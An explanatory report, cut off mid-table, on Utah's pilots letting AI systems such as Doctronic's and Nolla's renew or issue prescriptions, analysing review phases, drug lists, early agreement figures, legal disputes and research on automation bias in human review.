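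Normally only a licensed professional can authorize a prescription renewal in Utah. Under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend named rules for one company's AI for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. The Office published its contract with Doctronic as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, it is the final version, which the parties signed on October 23 and 24, 2025. The Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

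### One request for a refill

Suppose the patient whose blood pressure tablets run out on Friday takes lisinopril, a common drug on the contract's list. She asks for a renewal on Doctronic's website. The software must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the Office. She creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside service such as CLEAR or ID.me. The identity check is meant to stop patients from collecting extra refills through several accounts.

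She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to her identity. If it can't do this, it turns her away and gives her an email address for technical support.

Next, the software queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription, for example with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI takes a medical history in eight parts:

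1. The exact medicine, its dose, how often she takes it and how
2. The condition it treats
3. Whether it is working
4. New side effects
5. Other medicines and supplements that could interact with it
6. Recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests she needs
7. Allergies
8. Symptoms related to the medicine or the condition

For lisinopril, the answers that matter include dizziness, a persistent cough and pregnancy, because the drug can harm a fetus.

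The software checks the patient's answers against clinical guidelines. If they raise no warning, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must escalate any case that is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor must also approve the renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

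The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor instead of filling it. So even if doctors stop approving renewals in advance, one professional will still handle each prescription before the patient gets her tablets. But the pharmacist did not hear the patient's conversation with the AI and may know little about her beyond her past prescriptions.

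A renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary of the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore. The patient's own doctor gets no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell the doctor about the renewal, though it sends the data to Surescripts, where a doctor's record system can find it.

Doctronic's product follows a fixed order of steps, although the company calls it a "multi-agent AI system". The AI can choose how to ask its questions, but the state has mainly delegated to it the judgment at the end.

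### The list of 192 medicines

The contract allows the AI to renew only 192 listed medicines, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, birth control, inhalers and vitamin E. It can't renew controlled drugs, prescribe a new medicine or change a dose. Patients can get only a limited number of refills before they have to see a clinician in person or by video.

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the drugs are low risk. But the original list also included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can cause dangerous ones, and a headache pill containing butalbital, a sedative that can be addictive. The state has since removed both, leaving 190 drugs on the list.

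Five of the remaining drugs reduce blood clotting. Too much of one can cause serious bleeding, and a gap in treatment can lead to a stroke or heart attack. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed extra checks for three of them: apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. The AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned surgery, and would escalate the case if the patient answered yes to any question. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The memo did not mention ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the list, which carries a similar risk of bleeding.

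The memo defends the list partly on the grounds that it excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the memo's proposals, which also include a blood test and a doctor's visit for people taking the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone. The memo gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a medicine for which recent kidney tests matter.

### What the pharmacy record leaves out

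Surescripts shows what a patient has collected from pharmacies. A full medical record also contains test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and letters from hospitals.

Suppose the patient spent two nights in the hospital last month with kidney trouble, and the doctors told her to stop taking lisinopril. Her old prescription may still look active in the pharmacy data. The AI's questions cover recent changes in her health, so she will probably mention the hospital stay. But if she thinks the problem is over and doesn't mention it, the software may have no other source for that information.

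The Office replies that many ordinary renewals are approved with no more information than this. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without the doctor's permission, based on the prescription on file. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full records would hold it to a higher standard than some existing services.

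This is a fair point, but the Office acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. A doctor in an emergency room can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. The Office also concedes in its memo that a patient's past results matter most in long-term illness, the kind the pilot covers.

The Office considered requiring either access to the patient's record or a free video appointment. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer these and record the reason if a patient declines. It argued that a strict rule would shut out people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. Those patients may have the most to gain from an easy renewal. The Office also argued that a strict rule would add little safety because doctors were already reviewing every renewal in phase one, but that argument fails once the AI can send renewals by itself.

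### Three phases of review

The contract reduces human review in three steps:

| Phase | Who it covers | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the fact |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, after the fact |

Later accounts give different rules. Dinsmore describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the 10% sample applies in phase two.

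According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has amended the contract so that each group of medicines advances to phase two separately, once the AI has renewed 250 prescriptions within that group. The Office must also approve the move.

The Office lists no change to the reviews that follow, so the contract's rule seems to stand, with doctors checking every renewal in phase two and only a sample in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) supports this reading, since it describes phase two as requiring a clinician's review soon after the prescription is issued. It is less clear whether the 1,000 patients in phase two are now a total for the pilot or a number for each group.

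The amended rule is more cautious than the original. The contract sorts its medicines into nine classes. If these are the groups the rule refers to, doctors will have to review in advance at least 250 prescriptions from each class, or 2,250 in total, before the AI can act alone across the whole list. But some medicines could still move to phase two with little testing. The heart and blood pressure class has about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average only six per drug. Most of the 250 might be for a few popular drugs such as lisinopril, and a rarer one like chlorthalidone would move to phase two along with them.

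The contract also doesn't say what score Doctronic needs to pass phase one, though it names the measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The Office says its pilots ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate. Unless it publishes the figure for Doctronic, outsiders can't check whether a decision to advance the pilot was justified.

Another measure is the share of requests that the AI approves. A company can raise this figure just by making its software escalate fewer cases, so it should not count as evidence of safety.

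In April, 11 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every refill. That was a good reason to let phase one continue, but it doesn't support phase two.

### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor who works for Doctronic. Once the AI can send renewals by itself, this doctor may never have seen the request.

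A doctor who let someone else issue prescriptions in her name without considering them would normally risk disciplinary action. Under the contract, however, Utah's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI, provided that she only serves as the named prescriber and does not interact directly with the patient or another health professional.

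This gives the named doctor an odd incentive not to look at cases. She keeps the special protection if she never looks, but loses it if she notices a doubtful answer and phones the patient, even though handling the call competently would break no rule. The clause probably doesn't cover the doctors who review renewals in phase one, because they do more than lend their names.

The Office says the licensing standards for clinicians responsible for an AI tool are "untouched". The standards themselves may be unchanged, but the body that enforces them has agreed not to enforce them against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

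The clause does not stop patients from suing, and the contract preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed by Doctronic's AI. But the company's terms of service tried to limit those remedies by stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in its program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance for AI or self-insure.

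Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI. Mello notes that courts have not yet settled who is liable when such a system injures someone. A patient harmed by a bad renewal might sue the company, the named doctor or both, and would have to show what a competent prescriber would have done differently. Digital Diagnostics has made liability for its eye test clearer by accepting it in its contracts with clinics.

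### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A doctor reviewed each recommendation and agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

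Per 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI escalates, doctor considers this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalates, doctor considers this overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor accepted are the most important, because in phase two the AI would send them to the pharmacy. They were not necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may want a recent blood test for a patient who turns out to be well. In an earlier update, the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state reported that disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to Doctronic's own analysis. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months.

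The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first doctors objected. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors approved, and had objected to 9% of them (59 cases), both doctors would have approved only 596 of the 720 recommendations, or 83%.

Doctors disagree with each other, so nobody should expect them to agree with the AI every time. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but two doctors can agree and both be wrong. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the patient with kidney trouble never mentioned her hospital stay, the AI and both doctors could approve her lisinopril.

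The doctors also worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to reach phase two. Even if they were honest, they were judging a recommendation they had already seen, which invites automation bias. A stricter test would have outside doctors decide each case before seeing the AI's answer.

Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. If doctors had judged 100 recommendations and agreed with 91, for example, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 84% to 95%.

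Doctronic had offered other evidence when it applied for the pilot. In a study of 500 urgent care video visits, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study. The patients had new complaints, so the study provided little evidence about whether the AI could recognize that a long-standing prescription had become unsafe.

### If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious

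The 87 overly cautious escalations delay some patients and take up doctors' time. The Office considers caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications.

If Doctronic could remove only those 87 escalations, the AI would recommend 807 renewals per 1,000 requests instead of 720. But lowering the threshold would probably also let through some of the 193 cases that doctors wanted to see. If it let through one in ten of them, about 19 more patients per 1,000 would get a renewal that a doctor thought needed a closer look. That would nearly double the 22 that neither reviewer accepted.

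The published results would also no longer describe the software in use. The additional renewals would be those the AI had been least sure about, so doctors might well agree with fewer than 91% of them. To deal with this, the state could return the system to phase one after any major change. Mello warns of a related problem, "scope creep", in which vendors change an approved tool without the scrutiny it originally received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable medicines, such as those for diabetes, once the system has proved safe.

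### What 250 cases without serious harm can rule out

Suppose a group of medicines reaches 250 renewals and none has caused serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm were 1.2%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 250 cases (0.988 to the power of 250). So 250 clean cases rule out a rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out a lower one. For any reasonably large number of cases, dividing three by that number gives nearly the same answer:

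| Renewals without serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Serious harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 133 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The real rate is probably far below 1.2%, since most people who renew a medicine they have taken for years come to no harm, whoever approves the renewal. But 250 cases are too few to show this. A harm that affected one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of not appearing in those cases, yet it would injure about 100 people in 100,000 renewals.

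In phase one, a doctor reviews each renewal first, so a lack of harm may mean only that the doctors stopped the AI's mistakes. To judge whether the AI is ready to act alone, the state needs to know how many serious mistakes they stopped. If they stopped none in 250 recommendations, the same arithmetic would apply to the rate of serious mistakes, provided the doctors could recognize them.

Some harm also takes time to appear, or is never reported to the company. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may not notice for months, and the hospital that treats her has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. The contract requires the company to report only the bad outcomes it learns about.

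Under the amendment, the state counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If everyone in a group renewed two, 250 prescriptions would come from only 125 people. A problem such as undisclosed kidney disease affects both of a person's prescriptions, so finding no such problems in those 250 prescriptions would rule out only a rate above about 2.4% of patients.

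### What spot checks can miss

In phase three, doctors will check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and two are seriously wrong. The chance that neither mistake is in the sample is 90% if doctors check 5% of renewals and 81% if they check 10%. After six months and 12 such mistakes, the chance that doctors have seen none of them is still 54% if they check 5% and 28% if they check 10%.

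Spot checks are much better at finding common faults. If an update made the AI skip the allergy question in one conversation out of 20, a monthly sample of 100 would almost certainly include a few of those conversations. Spot checks are worst at finding faults with rarely renewed drugs. If only ten of the 2,000 renewals were for chlorthalidone, a 5% sample would contain none of them in about 60% of months.

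Doctors could improve the checks by reviewing more of the high-risk renewals and fewer of the others, keeping the total the same. If 60 of the 2,000 renewals were for drugs that reduce clotting, they could review all 60 and a random 40 of the rest, instead of a random 100. The contract calls for "a structured sampling approach", which seems to allow this.

Doctronic also has a language model review every conversation, so even the renewals that no doctor reads will get some check. The review may catch a skipped question or an obvious drug interaction, but it can't catch what the patient left out, and the second model may miss the same things as the first.

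Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from an American consumer group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in pilots of this kind. The criticism applies most clearly to phase three. In phase two a doctor still reviews every renewal, but the patient may already have collected her tablets, and the contract sets no deadline for the review. A doctor who reviewed the renewal within an hour could often cancel the prescription in time, but after a week he could only tell the patient to stop taking the tablets.

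### Whether renewals help patients

The state has no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it plans to measure most outcomes in later phases. Anecdotal feedback to the Office includes possible advantages, such as service at any hour and in several languages. Some pharmacists have also found the service convenient when a patient needs a prescription reauthorized.

Doctronic and the Office both cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription, including its cost. A faster renewal helps someone who can't get an appointment for three weeks, but does little for someone who can't afford the tablets, stops because of side effects or forgets to take them.

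These benefits still matter in judging the risk. If a patient with high blood pressure would otherwise go without lisinopril for three weeks, refusing her a renewal is also dangerous. The state could measure the benefit by comparing how often patients run out of medicine with and without access to the service, ideally by offering it to a random half of applicants.

### Phase two, the extension and the independent review

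In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills. As of early December 2026, neither the company nor the state appears to have announced that any group of medicines has entered phase two. The state should make such a move public, since the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for a quarterly public report of the current phase, the date of any advance and the results that justified it.

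The contract's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to a year, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the term ended. The Office says that state law permits two extensions and that neither is automatic, but it doesn't seem to have announced a decision. Without an extension, the suspended rules would apply again and the AI could no longer authorize renewals. Utah has meanwhile approved refill pilots by two other companies, Legion Health and August AI.

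An outside security test found potential weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately manipulating the system, though the Office considers harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office has also started an independent evaluation, which includes checking the data Doctronic reports, but no findings seem to be public yet. The evaluators could learn most by comparing a few hundred of the AI's recommendations with the patients' full medical records. That would show how often a patient like the one with kidney trouble gets a renewal her own doctor would have refused.

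## AI that starts a treatment, and the dispute over who may allow it

On October 5, 2026, Utah went beyond renewals and allowed an AI system to issue first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne can scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health and get a prescription for a cream or gel without visiting a doctor.

An AI has more to decide when it writes a first prescription than when it renews one. When Doctronic's AI renews lisinopril, a doctor has already diagnosed high blood pressure and chosen the drug and dose. The patient has taken the tablets, perhaps for years, and knows whether they make her dizzy. The AI only has to decide whether anything has changed. But if a patient has red bumps on her chin, the AI must work out whether they are acne, rosacea or an infection, judge how severe the problem is, choose a drug and check that she can use it safely, all without an earlier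 prescription that might reveal a mistake.

Letting an AI start a treatment isn't necessarily more dangerous than letting it renew one. The wrong acne cream usually irritates the skin and wastes a few weeks, while wrongly renewing apixaban, an anti-clotting drug on Doctronic's list, could cause serious bleeding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test an AI if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo. By that rule, acne is a sensible place to start. The main medical risk is probably a missed diagnosis, since acne can be a sign of a hormonal disorder that a doctor might have asked about.

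### Nolla's acne app

The patient proves her identity, consents, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes she gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The service starts at $4.99 a month. The software can select only from treatment pathways that people approved in advance, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That makes it more like the skin cancer software in British hospitals than an AI agent.

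The AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that causes severe birth defects. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsafe. A face scan can't show a pregnancy, so that exclusion depends on the patient's answer.

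As in Doctronic's pilot, review loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Who checks the prescriptions | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve each one in advance | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews each one after the fact, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect | None given |

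This timetable is the company's, and the state's description gives the same frequency of reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in stage two and weekly samples in stage three. Under the company's minimum times, stage three could start no earlier than December 28, 2026.

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The agreement target is a reasonable filter, because an AI whose prescriptions doctors would agree with only 90% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use. A system with a true rate of 96% would miss the target about one time in five, so missing it wouldn't prove much. The safety target is weaker, because 100 patients without serious harm would rule out only a serious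 harm rate above about 3%.

The two doctors review each case independently of each other, but at least one reviewer has ties to the company. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot.

### What needs the state's written consent

Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division must all sign an amendment before Nolla can change its plan, according to the Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). They would have to do so, for example, if Nolla wanted to add a pill, accept teenagers or drop a safety check. Nolla cannot use its regulatory relief for any service outside the plan.

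The agreement bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its AI's outputs, and Nolla had to submit its terms of service before launch. A check like this could have caught Doctronic's malpractice disclaimer, which the Office challenged months after that pilot began. However, the Office can waive these general obligations in writing without the licensing division's signature.

After a critical failure or severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

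### Legion and August

Utah has approved two more renewal pilots. In one, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. To justify the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce cites its estimate that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health services.

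Legion faces a much stricter test than Nolla. Doctors review its first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of its decisions, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%, which allows at most nine. If the true rate of agreement were 98%, Legion would pass the second test about one time in 200.

Doctronic would have failed Legion's first test, because doctors accepted only 97% of its recommended renewals, even with second opinions. The two companies' medicines differ, but it is hard to see why antidepressants should need a stricter published threshold than drugs that prevent strokes. A strict threshold may also make a doctor on the company's payroll hesitate to raise a fifth objection if it would hold up the rollout.

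The August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not started by October 8. August's app will authorize routine refills, and Expect's software will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the Nolla, August and Expect pilots could all eventually work without human review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators along with these pilots.

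### The medical board's letter and the state's reply

Doctors began objecting months before Nolla's launch. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had gone live. At a March meeting, the board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would change "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot to be suspended immediately.

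Their main medical argument was that every refill requires reassessment. Someone has to look for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose and check that the medicine still works. Without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that the AI asks about these things and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. However, a doctor approves every renewal only in phase one. An AI can ask about side effects, but it cannot take a blood pressure reading, and people with high blood pressure often feel fine.

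Taken literally, the board's claim is too strong, because American doctors routinely authorize several refills at once and pharmacies dispense them without any reassessment. But Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions after those refills have run out, which is often when the doctor meant to see the patient again. The limit on how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician reduces the risk of missing that reassessment, though it doesn't remove it.

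The state's other defense is that existing renewals often get little scrutiny. In a May 6 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the AI with busy clinics, telehealth companies and pharmacists' emergency refills. The Office is right that a patient who can't use the AI may not get a careful reassessment instead. But it admits that little national data exists on how closely doctors review renewals, so nobody can say whether the AI is better or worse than the usual process.

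The emergency refill is the weakest of these comparisons. In Utah it covers 30 days or the amount last dispensed, and in most states it is meant for patients whose prescriber can't be reached. It keeps the patient supplied until a doctor can decide, whereas Doctronic's AI decides in the doctor's place, for up to 90 days at a time.

The board also objected that nobody had consulted it. The state answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the law did not require it to consult the board, whose role is advisory. It also said the board should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting. The state may be right about the law, but the outcome supports the board's objection, because the earlier reviewers had left flecainide on the list. The Office proposed removing it only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about the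 list.

The Office seems to have accepted the point in practice. It now presents proposals to a working group of the medical board before approving them, and Nolla worked with the board before its launch.

Finally, the board suggested that "financial motivations" had overridden safety. The state replied that it had no interest in any company's profits. That answers the charge against the state, but Doctronic still earns more if its AI needs fewer doctors. Doctors have a financial interest too, since many charge for visits that an AI renewal might replace.

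### Whether the AI needs the full health record

The May memorandum recommended against requiring either the patient's health record or a free video appointment for every Doctronic renewal. Doctronic would only have to suggest these, and a patient could decline both. The Office worried that a strict rule would shut out the 10% to 25% of American adults who, by various estimates, have no regular doctor.

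But under the strict rule, a patient with no record could still have the free appointment. The rule would exclude only people who had no retrievable record and refused to talk to a clinician, probably a much smaller group. It would affect Doctronic more, because the company charges $4 for a renewal and would have to pay for the clinician's time. That might make the service unprofitable, which is a legitimate concern, but a separate one from access.

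The Office also expected its softer rule to produce useful data on why patients decline. Those reasons would help explain why records are hard to share, but would not show how often a missing record leads to a bad renewal.

A patient's record also matters for Legion. One example in the memorandum is a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, in which antidepressants can trigger mania. Legion's AI escalates signs of mania, but a patient who feels well may not mention the diagnosis.

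It is unclear whether the softer rule is in force. The Office's list of changes to Doctronic's contract does not mention health records.

### Objections from outside Utah

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the medical board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless there is independent evidence that they are safe. The College argued that evaluators should check not only whether the AI agrees with its reviewers, but also whether it misses significant problems, wrongly refuses refills or treats some groups of patients worse.

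This is a strong objection, because the doctors who review Doctronic's renewals see only what the AI has gathered. The state could reply that it needs a pilot to collect real-world evidence, but most of the evidence the College wants could come from the first phase, while doctors still approve every prescription. Extending that phase would take some of the doctors' time and put few patients at risk.

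Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported suspension. It warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly may approve an AI's recommendations without properly checking them. The first results suggest that this had not happened at Doctronic, since the first doctor objected to 9% of the AI's recommendations, but it could still happen as the number of requests grows. Public Citizen proposed that boards require records of when clinicians intervene or reject the AI's output, instead of assuming that a named doctor provides oversight.

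The group also wanted the Office to defer to the medical board on clinical safety, because the Office's expertise is in technology policy. That would have been reasonable for the list of drugs. But the board's members are medical professionals, and they may be too reluctant to let a machine do work that they now do.

### What Utah can waive

Utah regulates who may practice medicine in the state, so it can temporarily suspend its own licensing rules. Only the legislature or the responsible agency can change a rule permanently. Under Nolla's agreement, the licensing division limits its own power to act against the company. Other state bodies and patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law the agreement doesn't waive.

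Utah can't suspend federal law, and two parts of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act matter here. The first allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law. Utah responds that every prescription goes out under a licensed doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the doctor approves it "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system".

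No court seems to have tested that theory. It is plausible for a narrow protocol, since nurses already give vaccines under a doctor's standing order, but a nurse is a licensed professional who can see the patient. The companies' advertising also conflicts with the theory. Nolla calls its product the first AI in the country authorized to issue initial prescriptions, while the state's legal position depends on a doctor having issued them.

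The second part of the dispute is whether these systems are medical devices. Daniel Aaron, who teaches law at the University of Utah and has a medical degree, told KUER that an AI prescriber meets the definition of a device. Nolla's app seems the clearer case because it analyzes images of the patient's face and recommends treatment to the patient rather than to a clinician. Either feature can disqualify software from the exemption for tools that support clinicians. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a device and, if so, whether the company had the FDA's permission before launching it.

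Doctronic's argument is stronger while doctors approve every renewal, because its AI is then advising a professional who can reject the advice. Once the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, that argument largely no longer applies. Removing the doctor's approval could therefore change the software's status under federal law, even if the code stayed the same.

The FDA has so far signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But not intervening does not amount to authorization, and the agency could change its mind. Aaron objects that patients have neither the state's usual checks nor the federal ones. He is right about the state's usual checks, but Utah has replaced some of them with staged reviews, monthly reports and audits. The drawback is that the office running these checks also has a mandate to foster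 innovation.

### The federal bill and other states

A bill in Congress would settle who counts as a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it as a device. Utah's permission would still not be enough by itself. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A similar bill from Schweikert lapsed two years earlier.

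Like Utah, Arizona and Texas have created programs for testing AI under relaxed rules, and Wyoming was preparing one in January 2026, according to Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*. Before an AI could prescribe under one of these programs, a company would have to apply and regulators would have to agree. Utah's program began with less contentious products, including a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

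Utah's waivers also apply only within the state. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's note written before Nolla's launch, points to unanswered questions for pharmacies and providers that operate in several states. A mail-order pharmacy in another state, for example, might receive a valid Utah prescription that its own state's rules don't allow it to fill.

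## How much human reviewers catch

Employers, brokers and health regulators rely on human approval to stop an AI system's mistakes. In experiments, people miss many of these mistakes, especially if they see the AI's answer before forming their own. People often do better with AI than without it, but it is less clear that they do better than the AI would alone.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes corrects 20. But if she also overrules 3% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds about 29 new mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to about 59. To improve the result, she has to overrule fewer than about 2% of the correct decisions. If the system made only ten mistakes and she still caught 40% of them, she would have to overrule no more than three of the 990 correct decisions.

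Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A doctor reviewing prescription renewals might delay ten good ones by a day and stop one that would have damaged a patient's kidneys. She would have made more mistakes than she corrected, but most patients would still want her to review their renewals.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

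Checking takes time, and most checks find no error. If one prescription renewal in 100 is wrong, a doctor may read dozens of good ones before she reaches a bad one, and by then she may be skimming. The MedPath registration for a trial involving doctors lists time limits, fatigue and financial incentives for speed among the likely causes of automation bias. It also lists diffusion of responsibility, in which each party assumes that another has done the checking.

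Reviewers catch fewer errors when they are missing information. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an AI's answer when it is harder to verify. Written reasons from the AI don't reliably help, and they sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

Seeing a suggestion before the evidence can influence what people look for. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

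Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of those cases wrong. The AI was simulated, though, and its 30% error rate was far higher than a hospital would tolerate.

### The University of Washington experiment on CVs

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racially biased hiring tool. They recruited American adults online and analyzed the choices of 528 of them. Each participant worked through four vacancies, drawn from 16 jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and had four minutes per vacancy to read five CVs and pick three people to interview.

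Four of the five candidates were men with similar qualifications, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models.

Since participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favor one race. For the better-paid jobs, their choices closely followed the recommendations:

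| AI's recommendations | Share favoring white candidates | Participants who picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
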